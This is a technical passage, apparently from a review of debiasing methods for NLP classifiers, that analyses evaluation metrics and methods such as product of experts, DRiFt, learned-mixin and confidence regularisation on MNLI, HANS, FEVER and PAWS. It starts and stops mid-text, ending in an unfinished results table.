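Overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of each label in the test set. On PAWS, the question pairs with scrambled words, Utama and colleagues scored the two labels separately. Compared with standard BERT, product of experts lowered accuracy on paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0% and raised it on the other pairs from 9.8% to 49.9%. If 31.3% of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in the Quora part of PAWS overall, overall accuracy rises by 19 points, from 37% to 57%. With equal numbers of each label, it would rise by only 7 points. In both cases, the 26-point loss on paraphrases is not visible in the overall accuracy.

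In toxicity detection, errors in different cells cause different kinds of harm. Ravuru and Srivastava's standard BERT averaged 92.6% on CivilComments but 59.0% in its worst cell. They also compared two versions of product of experts with different lists of cues. The version with their automatically discovered cues had lower accuracy in its worst cell, 66.0% against 69.3%, but it was more accurate in all eight cells of harmless comments that mention an identity and less accurate in all eight toxic ones. A moderator who mainly wants to avoid flagging harmless comments about these groups might well prefer the version with discovered cues.

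Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the worst group is small. If MNLI's matched set is divided by label and by whether a negation word is present, the hardest group is neutral pairs with negation. It has only 87 pairs, so each one changes accuracy by 1.15 percentage points. The best two methods for BERT in Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison scored 73.9% and 73.2% on this group, a difference of less than one pair per run. Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward, because the lowest score tends to come from a group whose measured accuracy is below its true accuracy by chance. If six groups of 87 pairs each had a true accuracy of 80%, the expected minimum would be about 75%.

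### Consistency when the label changes

Label-changing counterfactuals come in pairs, so a study can score each pair as a unit. For $M$ pairs of an original $x_i$ with label $y_i$ and an edited copy $x_i'$ with label $y_i'$, the consistency score is

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}(x_i') = y_i']$$

Román Jaimes used it on a contrast set, a collection of such pairs, built from 468 SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain phrases strongly tied to one label. A language model edited each premise to change the label and left the hypothesis unchanged. Two language models then checked every edit, and Román Jaimes kept only the edits that passed both checks.

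A standard ELECTRA-Small classifier scored 81.6% on the 936 originals and copies, but its consistency was only 63.5%. Román Jaimes takes the gap as a sign that the classifier is often right for the wrong reasons. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because consistency $C$ and accuracy $A$ over all the texts must satisfy

$$2A - 1 \le C \le A$$

Consistency equals accuracy, $A$, if errors always occur in both members of a pair, and falls to $2A-1$ if they never do. An accuracy of 81.6% therefore allows any consistency from 63.2% to 81.6%. If errors in the two members were independent and equally frequent, consistency would be 66.6%.

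The score is close to the lower limit. The published percentages imply that the classifier got both texts right in 297 pairs, exactly one right in 170 and neither right in one. If the errors arose only because some pairs were difficult, we would expect it to get both texts wrong more often. The pattern fits a classifier that often repeats its answer after the premise has changed, although the percentages alone can't show which wrong answers it gave.

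A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 49.3% accuracy and 0% consistency. The two members of each pair share a hypothesis but have different labels, so a classifier that can't see the premises must give both the same answer and gets at most one right. Its consistency is therefore always 0%, and its accuracy can't exceed 50%. The result confirms that hypothesis cues alone can't solve a pair, but it doesn't show how the standard classifier works.

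The standard classifier's drop in accuracy from 89.4% on the full SNLI validation set to 81.6% on the contrast set is harder to interpret. Román Jaimes selected the originals for their cue phrases and never edited an example to make its label neutral, so the share of neutral examples fell from a third to a sixth. Reporting accuracy separately for the 468 originals and their edited copies would isolate the effect of the edits.

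### Flip rate when the label stays the same

For label-preserving edits, the usual score is the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')]$$

The flip rate formula doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that makes the same wrong prediction before and after the edit counts as stable. Evaluations therefore need to report accuracy alongside flip rates.

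Alavi had a language model rewrite 3,000 MNLI pairs using twelve instructions, such as adding a negation, lengthening the hypothesis or changing the names. Alavi kept a rewrite only if a separate NLI classifier labelled the original pair correctly and gave the same label a probability of at least one half on the rewrite. The reported flip rate is the average of the rates for the twelve instructions, so rare kinds of edit count as much as common ones.

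Ordinary mistakes also affect this score. If an edit preserves the label and the classifier gets only one of the two versions right, that pair counts as a flip whether or not a shortcut was responsible. Alavi's results suggest that these mistakes matter, since the methods that lost more accuracy on MNLI also had larger increases in flip rate. Product of experts lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and raised the flip rate by 0.9. A variant with a general-purpose weak classifier as its biased model lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and raised the flip rate by 1.7, and for JTT the changes were 4.9 and 4.3. A higher flip rate after debiasing may therefore reflect a less accurate classifier rather than one that relies more on shortcuts.

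A low flip rate can also hide reliance on shortcuts when several of them point to the same label. In one of Alavi's image experiments, a network classified cats and dogs with the help of eight artificial shortcuts. Randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of its predictions, because the others still pointed to the same label, but accuracy was zero when all eight pointed to the wrong label. A search based on flips found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the network's score, which can change without flipping the prediction, found all eight in every run.

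### Why flip rate and HANS can disagree

Both a lower flip rate and a higher HANS score count as signs of robustness, but one can improve while the other gets worse. In Alavi's experiment, product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 69.8% while the flip rate worsened from 10.9% to 11.8%. Short training with PEEL cut the flip rate to 8.6%, but HANS accuracy fell to 57.2%. Training three times as long left the flip rate almost unchanged at 8.7% and raised HANS accuracy to 62.4%.

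The rewrites explain much of the disagreement. At most 2.1% of the accepted ones resembled the non-entailment pairs in HANS, where every hypothesis word also appears in the premise, even though one instruction was to increase word overlap. A classifier can therefore become stable on nearly all of these rewrites and still follow the overlap rule on HANS.

It is less certain that short PEEL training harmed HANS accuracy, because the 1.8-point fall is not much larger than the variation between runs. However, another method in the study showed a similar dip. It searched for the kinds of edit that changed predictions most and trained on them one after another. HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after the first kind, which lengthened the hypothesis, then rose to 62.3% after the method added more kinds. Alavi interprets the dip as the effect described earlier, in which removing one shortcut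 exposes reliance on another.

Counterfactual scores can also disagree with each other, because each depends on its own set of edits. Ravuru and Srivastava used edits that remove specific cues, such as high word overlap, and measured how far each edit moved the probability of the label tied to that cue. Product of experts reduced this movement by 52% on average, though the reduction varied greatly between runs. By this measure, the method made BERT less dependent on the shortcuts, but BERT looked slightly less stable with the method when tested on Alavi's broader set of edits.

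Low sensitivity to edits doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups reduced this sensitivity by 62%, more than product of experts did. But it lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points, and Ravuru and Srivastava found no gain in robustness.

### Variation between training runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times to measure how much HANS scores vary between runs. They changed only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the non-entailment cells of HANS varied much more.

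| Test cell | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap in general | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Complete grammatical unit | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

Within the first cell, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy varied about as widely on three of the cell's other four constructions. The exception was passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers", on which every run scored 4% or less. Since each cell makes up a sixth of HANS, variation in the first cell alone could change the total by more than eight points, about as much as many debiasing methods improve it.

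These differences are too large to come from the choice of test pairs, since sampling error with 5,000 pairs in a cell is below one point. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 classifiers, which found that those that did relatively well in the first cell and those that followed the overlap rule lie in separate basins, meaning regions of weight settings with low training loss that are separated by higher loss. The runs thus seem to reach different kinds of solution, so an average over three runs may not describe any of them well.

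On small in-distribution test sets, by contrast, most of the variation between training runs can be sampling error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that across 1,000 runs of BERT-base on a small paraphrase dataset, the test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar text. Choosing the best of many runs by validation score gains very little, since the 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

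A drop of a few tenths of a point on MNLI therefore means little in a debiasing study unless it recurs over several runs. PEEL's apparent gain of 0.2 points after short training is within the noise, but the 1.3-point drop with product of experts is larger than the range of accuracies across McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs.

Comparisons on HANS need even more runs. Alavi compared two training sets, one with edits chosen from the classifier's own mistakes and one with all twelve kinds of edit. Over three runs, the classifier trained on the first set scored 2.0 points lower on HANS (p = 0.15). With two more runs, the difference was 2.4 points (p = 0.04). The second result calls for caution because Alavi describes the extra runs as post hoc, and adding runs after seeing a result makes a low p-value easier to reach.

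### Baselines that differ between studies

The average HANS score of BERT-base after standard training also differs between studies. It was 52.4% for Ravuru and Srivastava, 59.0% for Alavi and 61.1% for Utama and colleagues, and the cell averages of McCoy and colleagues imply about 57%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of almost nine points between averages of three and five runs. The training settings probably matter more. Ravuru and Srivastava used a learning rate of 0.00001, Alavi used 0.00002 and Utama and colleagues used 0.00005, so HANS accuracy rose with the learning rate across these three studies. The studies also differed in other settings, so this pattern does not establish that the learning rate caused the difference.

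Because of these differences, nearly the same final score can be a gain in one study and a loss in another. JTT reached 58.2% on HANS in Ravuru and Srivastava's study, 5.8 points above their baseline, and 58.3% in Alavi's, 0.7 points below the baseline there.

Split into entailment and non-entailment halves, the two studies' results agree more than the totals suggest. Accuracy on the entailment half fell from about 99% to 85% in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment and from 98% to 83% in Alavi's. The results differed mainly on the non-entailment half, where accuracy rose from 5% to 31% for Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT and from 20% to 34% for Alavi's. Ravuru and Srivastava's table shows entailment accuracy below 97% for JTT, although they write that it stayed above 97% for every method except one that erases features from BERT's internal representation.

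Comparing a method with another study's baseline can also make it look much weaker than it is. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment, product of experts reached 63.8%, a gain of 11.4 points over their own baseline. Measured against the baseline of Utama and colleagues, the gain would be 2.7 points. Readers can't detect this problem from MNLI accuracy, since standard BERT scored 84.3% for Utama and colleagues and 84.6% for Alavi.

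### What an average over test sets hides

Some studies combine several test sets into one average. Alavi reports such an average for the Shortcut Suite, which contains an ordinary sample of MNLI and six sets that each target a shortcut. For product of experts with a general-purpose biased model, the average fell only slightly, from 63.4% to 63.1%, although the classifier gained 2.6 points on its worst shortcut set and 9.3 points on the non-entailment half of HANS, and lost 2.1 points on MNLI. JTT lowered the average by 2.7 points but raised the lowest score among the shortcut sets by 1.6 points.

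An average also depends on which shortcuts it includes and how many sets test each one. Three of the six shortcut sets test the same kinds of word overlap as HANS. The other three test negation, the position of the relevant text, and an archaic, biblical style. A method aimed at word overlap can therefore improve half of the shortcut scores at once. In Alavi's comparison, product of experts with hand-built overlap features had the highest average, 68.9%, but a worse flip rate than standard training.

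## Down-weighting examples that a biased model can solve

Product of experts combines a classifier's predictions with those of a separate, biased model during training, to keep the classifier from learning the biased model's shortcut. The biased model already gets the easy examples right, so the classifier gains little from using the shortcut on them. It learns mostly from the examples where the shortcut fails or doesn't help.

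### How product of experts works

The developer first trains the biased model on features that are too limited to solve the task itself. Utama and colleagues targeted word overlap with a small network whose inputs included the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and cue words with a network whose only input was the hypothesis. The developer then freezes the biased model and trains the main classifier, such as BERT, on the full text.

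For each training example, the biased model gives every label $k$ a probability $b_k$ and the main classifier gives it a probability $p_k$. Product of experts multiplies them and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p' = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed from $p'$ instead of $p$, and training changes only the main classifier's weights. At test time the developer discards the biased model and uses $p$ alone.

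The effect on learning shows in the gradient. If $z_k$ is the main classifier's score for label $k$ before the softmax and $y$ is the correct label, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p'_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

Standard training uses the same formula with $p_k$ in place of $p'_k$. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis is "Two dogs are running", so the correct label is entailment. The main classifier still gives each label a probability of one third. The biased model relies only on the fact that the premise contains every hypothesis word, and it gives entailment 90% and the other labels 5% each. In standard training, this pair pushes the entailment score up with a strength of $1 - 0.33 = 0.67$. With product of experts, $p'$ for entailment is 0.9, so the strength is only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

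For a pair with full overlap whose correct label is neutral, standard training pushes the entailment score down by 0.33, and product of experts pushes it down by 0.9. In the earlier MNLI count, the overlap rule gets 2,158 pairs right and 261 wrong. If each of the two models gave every pair the same probabilities, the upward pushes in standard training would total about 1,439 and the downward ones 87, so the classifier would learn to link overlap with entailment. With product of experts, the totals would be 216 and 235, which nearly cancel, so training would do little to teach the classifier that link.

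The totals cancel only if the biased model has the right confidence. If it gave entailment a probability of 99% on these pairs, the totals would be 22 upward and 258 downward, and the main classifier would learn to treat overlap as evidence against entailment. In the log-odds model described earlier, a well-calibrated biased model supplies exactly the shortcut's weight, so the main classifier only has to learn the core feature's weight.

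### DRiFt and learned-mixin

He and colleagues arrived at the same procedure by a different route and called it DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". They add the scores of the two models and train the main classifier on whatever error the biased model leaves. With cross-entropy loss, adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities, so for classification DRiFt is product of experts. Their derivation gives another view of it. Up to a constant, training maximises

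$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ \log p_y - \log \sum_k b_k\, p_k \Big]$$

where $\log p_y$ alone would be standard training. The subtracted term penalises the main classifier for putting its probability on the same labels as the biased model. When the biased model is certain and correct, the two parts have equal and opposite gradients, and the main classifier learns nothing from the example. When the biased model gives every label the same probability, the example has its ordinary gradient.

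A cruder alternative is to delete every example that the biased model gets right. He et al. also tried this, and it works badly because the shortcut predicts the wrong label in most of the remaining examples, so the classifier learns the shortcut in reverse. After they deleted the pairs that a model with hand-built overlap features could solve, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%, and it answered "non-entailment" almost every time on HANS.

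Learned-mixin, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer introduced in 2019, lets the main classifier decide how much of the biased model to use on each example:

$$p' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big)$$

The weight $g(x)$ is never negative and is learned along with the model's other parameters. A weight of zero gives standard training, and a weight of one gives product of experts. With a weight of two, the push from the pair about the dogs would shrink from 0.1 to 0.006. Training could ignore the biased model by setting the weight to zero, so the method adds a penalty that keeps the weighted biased model from becoming uninformative. The developer has to choose the strength of this penalty, but challenge sets such as HANS often come without separate data for choosing it, so Utama and colleagues kept the default.

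### Early results

He et al. (2019) compared three classifiers: BERT; ESIM, a recurrent network that reads words in order; and decomposable attention, an older model that matches words between the sentences and ignores their order. With standard training, they scored 84.5%, 78.1% and 72.2% on MNLI, respectively. The table shows how many points each lost with DRiFt, depending on which features the biased model could use.

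| Biased model's input | Biased model's accuracy | Drop, BERT | Drop, ESIM | Drop, decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 52.5% | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Overlap, negation and length features | 65.4% | 2.8 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| Words of both sentences, unordered | 66.1% | 2.4 | 9.3 | 15.9 |

Weaker architectures lost more accuracy. Decomposable attention is close to a bag-of-words model, so when the biased model is also a bag of words, the main classifier can learn little beyond what the biased model has already learnt. BERT can learn more. The drop also tends to grow with the accuracy of the biased model. On SNLI, BERT lost 1.0 point with a biased model that was right 61.8% of the time, 4.3 points with one at 76.7% and 6.1 points with one at 81.2%. A biased model that accurate has learnt part of the task as well as the shortcuts, and DRiFt discourages the main classifier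 from learning that part.

On HANS, the same experiments produced large gains for BERT. He et al. report an F1 score for each label, which combines the share of that label's pairs a classifier finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label. A classifier that always answers "entailment" gets 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment, and standard BERT scored close to that. With the hand-built features, BERT's non-entailment score rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for word overlap in general, from 0.4 to 41.2 where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 11.9 to 61.0 where it is a complete grammatical unit. Its entailment scores also rose, by 4.5 to 10.2 points, so BERT was not just answering "non-entailment" more often.

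The gains didn't carry over to another test of the same shortcuts. In a stress test that adds the irrelevant phrase "false is not true", standard BERT almost never recognised entailment, with an F1 score of 2.4. DRiFt raised this only to 4.3, even though the biased model's features included negation. In a similar test aimed at word overlap, DRiFt lowered the score from 19.2 to 15.0. He and colleagues suggest that the added phrases disturb a classifier in ways that don't involve the shortcut.

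A year later, Utama and colleagues ran product of experts and learned-mixin on several datasets, with five runs each. Product of experts with overlap features raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.2% and lowered its accuracy on the matched MNLI test set by 1.6 points. The HANS gain came almost entirely from two of the three kinds of overlap. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.3% on unbroken stretches of shared words and from 57.9% to 69.6% on shared grammatical units. Judging by the average, it barely moved from 72.4% on overlap in general. The 1.6-point drop is less certain than the HANS gain because limits on MNLI test submissions allowed the team to submit only one run per method.

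Learned-mixin did worse with the same biased model, reaching 64.9% on HANS. When the biased model used only the hypothesis, learned-mixin lowered accuracy on the MNLI test set by 5.1 points and raised it on the test set's hard subset by 2.4. Product of experts lowered accuracy on the test set by 1.8 points and raised it on the hard subset by 3.0.

The results on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, were less favourable to both methods. The FEVER-Symmetric columns refer to two releases of that test set.

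| Training | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Reweighting by phrase | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

Learned-mixin lost 2.7 points on FEVER and gained 0.5 on the second version of the symmetric set, which is well within the variation between runs. The last row is a simpler method from Schuster and colleagues, which gives each claim a fixed weight based on how strongly its phrases correlate with the labels. It matched or beat product of experts on both symmetric sets and lost only 0.3 points on FEVER. So part of the accuracy that product of experts lost on FEVER was avoidable, even for a method that reweights examples.

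### Where the lost accuracy goes

Utama and colleagues examined one product-of-experts classifier trained on MNLI and found that most of its lost accuracy was on examples that the biased model could solve. They attribute this to a loss of training signal, since the classifier gets almost no reward for solving these examples, which has much the same effect as training on a smaller dataset. They then put the biased model back at test time by predicting with $p'$ instead of $p$. This raised accuracy on MNLI to the level of standard BERT, but it also lowered accuracy on HANS to standard BERT's poor level.

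This add-back test shows that the biased model held what the main classifier was missing, but not that a lack of training signal was the problem. The log-odds model's first example gives the same result as the experiment with no training signal missing. There, product of experts with unlimited data produces a main classifier that uses only the core feature, and adding the biased model back returns both the lost five points and the failure when the shortcut reverses.

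An experiment by He and colleagues separates the two causes better. They put a label word such as "entailment" in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The word was the correct label on a chosen share of the training pairs and random on the rest. It was random on all test pairs, so a classifier that ignored it lost no useful information. When the word was correct on 90% of training pairs, standard training lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with training on unmodified data, while DRiFt with a hypothesis-only biased model lost at most about 5.

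DRiFt was also tested with an ideal biased model that sees only the added word. In this case, DRiFt amounts to training only on the pairs where the word is uninformative. Accuracy was always higher than with standard training, but it still fell when the word was informative in a large share of pairs. At 90%, only about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs remain, and the drop in accuracy can only come from missing training signal. If the word is correct on every training pair, the main classifier gets no gradient and ends up guessing. No choice of weights helps then, and the developer needs new or edited examples.

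Both causes probably contribute on MNLI. The strongest sign that missing signal matters is the result for confidence regularisation, which keeps training on the easy examples but with less certain targets. In the same study, it reached 69.1% on HANS without lowering MNLI test accuracy. If ignoring overlap had made the 1.6-point loss unavoidable, confidence regularisation should have lost accuracy too.

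Down-weighting does not always reduce accuracy. On IMDb, Ravuru and Srivastava gave the biased model eight sentiment-word cues, such as "excellent" and "terrible". Product of experts scored 92.0%, against 92.1% for standard training, presumably because the classifier could learn from the many other signs of opinion that a film review usually contains. However, this was a single run, and there was little bias to correct, since BERT's predictions hardly changed when they edited these words out.

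### Known and unknown shortcuts

Two studies from 2026 repeated product of experts on MNLI with BERT-base. The table puts their results beside those of 2020.

| Study | What the biased model uses | MNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Hand-built overlap features | 84.6% → 83.0% | 61.1% → 69.2% |
| Alavi | Hand-built overlap features | 84.6% → 83.3% | 59.0% → 69.8% |
| Alavi | A general weak classifier | 84.6% → 82.5% | 59.0% → 59.8% |
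| Ravuru and Srivastava | Automatically discovered cues | 84.6% → 83.7% | 52.4% → 63.8% |

When the biased model targets the right shortcut, the three studies report similar results. Product of experts raises accuracy on HANS by 8 to 11 points and lowers it on MNLI by 0.9 to 1.6 points. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) calls the method's accuracy "on par with standard training", which is a little generous because the drop on MNLI, though small, appears in all three studies.

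In the third row, the biased model had no information about which shortcut to look for. This approach assumes that a weak classifier learns the easiest patterns first and that these tend to be shortcuts. In Alavi's experiment, it lowered MNLI accuracy more and gained almost nothing on HANS overall. Accuracy rose 9.3 points on the non-entailment half of HANS but fell 7.7 points on the entailment half. Randomly switching answers, as in the earlier calculation for JTT, would account for all but about three points of that gain.

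In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, a language model proposes cues. Statistical tests and edited examples then show which ones BERT relies on, and the biased model gets only that list. The developer doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from about 5% to 33%, while accuracy on the entailment half fell from about 99% to 95%. A version that also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and cue gained 12.6 points on HANS overall and stayed within 1.2 points of the standard model's accuracy on MNLI. It beat plain product of experts by only 1.2 points on HANS, and both methods varied by more than four points between runs. On one HANS subset, which tests word overlap in general, the plain method's three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%.

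Knowing the shortcut may matter less than the contrast in Alavi's results suggests. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a biased model that used only the ten single words most strongly tied to a label. Such a model can't represent overlap because it can't compare the two sentences. HANS accuracy still reached 60.5%, about 8 points above standard training. This result came from a single run, but He and colleagues found something similar. With a biased model that read only the hypothesis, BERT's non-entailment score for overlap in general was 79.8, compared with 70.9 with hand-built overlap features. Those features were clearly better for the other two kinds of overlap.

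It is unclear why a biased model that can't detect overlap should help on HANS. Any method that down-weights easy pairs may raise the relative weight of the few overlap exceptions in MNLI, because those pairs tend to be hard for other reasons too. If so, the benefit would depend on which pairs a particular weak model finds easy, and a general weak classifier could help in one study and fail in another. A developer who can name the shortcut has much better evidence that down-weighting will help.

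### Shortcut information inside the classifier

One objection to these methods is that they change a classifier's answers without removing the shortcut from its internal representation, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the answer. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the representations from trained BERT classifiers. The probe predicted whether the premise contained all the words in the hypothesis. Half of the pairs in its data had full overlap, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

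Besides accuracy, they measured how quickly the probe learnt, because a probe with enough data can sometimes extract a property that the representation barely contains. The measure treats the overlap labels as a message to transmit. The probe predicts each new batch of labels after training on the earlier ones, and the better it predicts, the fewer bits are needed to correct it. The compression score is the number of bits needed without any prediction divided by the number needed with the probe:

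$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{|D| \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of possible values (two for overlap), and $L_{\text{online}}$ is the number of bits needed with the probe. The probe was trained on 18,542 MNLI examples, so a score of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and a score of 4.0 to about 4,600.

The next table compares classifiers by this score and by their accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs that test word overlap in general. Debiased focal loss, which is related to product of experts, multiplies the loss on each example by $(1 - b_y)^\gamma$, where $b_y$ is the biased model's probability for the correct label and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls as $b_y$ rises. TinyBERT is a small pretrained model used here as a general weak classifier.

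| Classifier | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on MNLI | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Debiasing made overlap easier to extract, and the classifiers that did best on these HANS pairs were among the easiest to extract it from. The same held for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise, where product of experts raised compression from 3.2 to 4.2 and HANS accuracy from 6.5% to 17.4%. The TinyBERT row is further evidence that a general weak classifier can sometimes work, but it covers only non-entailment pairs, so part of the gain could come from answering "non-entailment" more often.

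The finding rules out the idea that these methods work by erasing the shortcut, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifiers still follow it. A probe measures whether information is present, and a classifier can encode overlap without treating it as a sign of entailment. It may even need that information to give word order more weight when two sentences share most of their words. Standard training had already made overlap easy to extract, and product of experts raised the probe's accuracy by only three points.

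Another, less welcome explanation is that the main classifier uses the shortcut in reverse, which still requires representing it. As the counts for MNLI showed, an overconfident biased model leads the main classifier to treat overlap as evidence against entailment. Probes can't distinguish this from more careful reading, but accuracy on the entailment half of HANS gives some indication. In Alavi's experiment with overlap features, that accuracy fell by 17 points, which suggests that some reversal took place alongside the real improvement.

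Retraining a debiased classifier can be risky for developers. The probe is a single linear layer, like the classifier's last layer, so if a developer retrains that last layer on data with the original shortcut, the shortcut is likely to still be available and somewhat easier to pick up than before debiasing.

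## Lowering confidence instead of discarding examples

Utama and colleagues introduced confidence regularisation in 2020 to avoid the loss of training signal in product of experts. The classifier still trains on pairs that a biased model can solve, but with less certain targets. The easier a pair is for the biased model, the less confident the classifier should be about its label.

### How the soft targets work

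The method builds on knowledge distillation, in which one classifier (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each label. Here both are BERT-base, and the teacher has already had standard training on the full dataset. For each training example, let $\hat{p}_j$ be the teacher's probability for label $j$, and let $\beta$ be the biased model's probability for the correct label. The student's target $s_j$ and its loss $L$ are

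$$s_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}, \qquad L = -\sum_j s_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the student's own probability for label $j$. The developer computes the targets once, before training the student, and has no settings to tune.

Suppose the teacher assigns 90% to entailment, the correct label, and 8% and 2% to the other two labels. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the exponent is 0.2, and the three probabilities become 0.98, 0.60 and 0.46. Dividing by their sum gives targets of about 48%, 30% and 22%. The labels keep their order, but a student that matches these targets is much less confident than the teacher. With $\beta = 0$ the targets equal the teacher's probabilities, and with $\beta = 1$ every label gets a third. In general, the formula multiplies the log-odds between any two labels by $1-\beta$.

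In standard training, a classifier that used only word overlap would learn to give MNLI pairs with full overlap an 89% probability of entailment, because 89% of them are entailment. Now suppose the biased model always gives entailment 90%, and the teacher always gives the correct label 90%, with the rest split as before. The soft targets for entailment then average about 37%, so overlap becomes very weak evidence for entailment. This relies on the teacher correctly classifying the full-overlap pairs that are not entailment. On those pairs $\beta$ is low, so the target stays close to the teacher's prediction, and a mistake that the teacher makes because of the shortcut passes to the student almost unchanged.

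Utama and colleagues' claim that the student has enough incentive to learn from every example is only partly true. At the start of training, when the student gives each label a third, the target of 48% raises the entailment score with a gradient of 0.15, compared with 0.20 for product of experts with the same biased model. The advantage of soft targets is that the student must itself rank entailment first to minimize the loss, whereas in product of experts the biased model can supply the answer. This advantage shrinks as the biased model becomes more certain. With $\beta = 0.99$ the targets are 34%, 33% and 33%, so the student learns almost nothing from the example.

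### Results on inference and fact checking

Over five runs with overlap features, confidence regularisation kept average MNLI accuracy at 84.3% and raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%. Product of experts gained about as much on HANS, but its standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points, compared with 1.2 for confidence regularisation. Both methods improved on the same kinds of HANS examples. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy by 13.8 points on examples with unbroken stretches of shared words and by 9.3 on those with shared grammatical units, but by only 0.9 on those with general word overlap.

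With a hypothesis-only biased model, the method raised accuracy on MNLI's hard subset by 1.5 points, half the gain from product of experts. In the one run submitted to the MNLI test server, accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the matched set and rose by 0.9 on the mismatched set, so there is no clear sign of an overall loss. On FEVER, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.4%, and on the two versions of the symmetric set it rose from 57.9% to 60.5% and from 64.4% to 66.2%.

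Two further experiments separated the parts of the method.

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Distillation without the bias-dependent scaling | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary labels, weighted by the scaled probability | 84.7% | 65.3% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 69.1% |

Distillation alone accounted for 3.3 of the 8 points gained on HANS, although it used no information about word overlap. The method in the third row down-weights easy examples without losing MNLI accuracy. It weights each example by the scaled probability of the correct label, which can't fall below a third if the teacher ranks that label first. Product of experts can reduce an example's influence almost to zero, so such a floor may be enough to prevent much of the accuracy loss.

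Later work casts some doubt on how much distillation helps. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, compared classifiers trained with and without a teacher, using standard training and eight debiasing methods. On text, distillation raised or lowered average out-of-distribution accuracy by no more than about one point. It also made classifiers more confident, whereas confidence regularisation aims to make them less confident. The researchers did not lower the teachers' confidence on biased examples, so the study tests the distillation step rather than the full method.

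Utama and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the number of predictions. On matched MNLI, the error fell from 9.0 points with standard training to 5.4. It was 7.7 with product of experts and 9.9 with learned-mixin. Standard BERT tends to be overconfident, so any method that trains it to be less certain should reduce the error somewhat. On HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, however, the debiased classifier was also more often right when its confidence was high.

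### The "balance point" on question pairs

The results were less favourable on QQP and PAWS, the two sets of question pairs. Utama and colleagues again used overlap features and scored duplicates (paraphrases) and non-duplicates separately.

| Training | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | PAWS, mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% | 53.4% |
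| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
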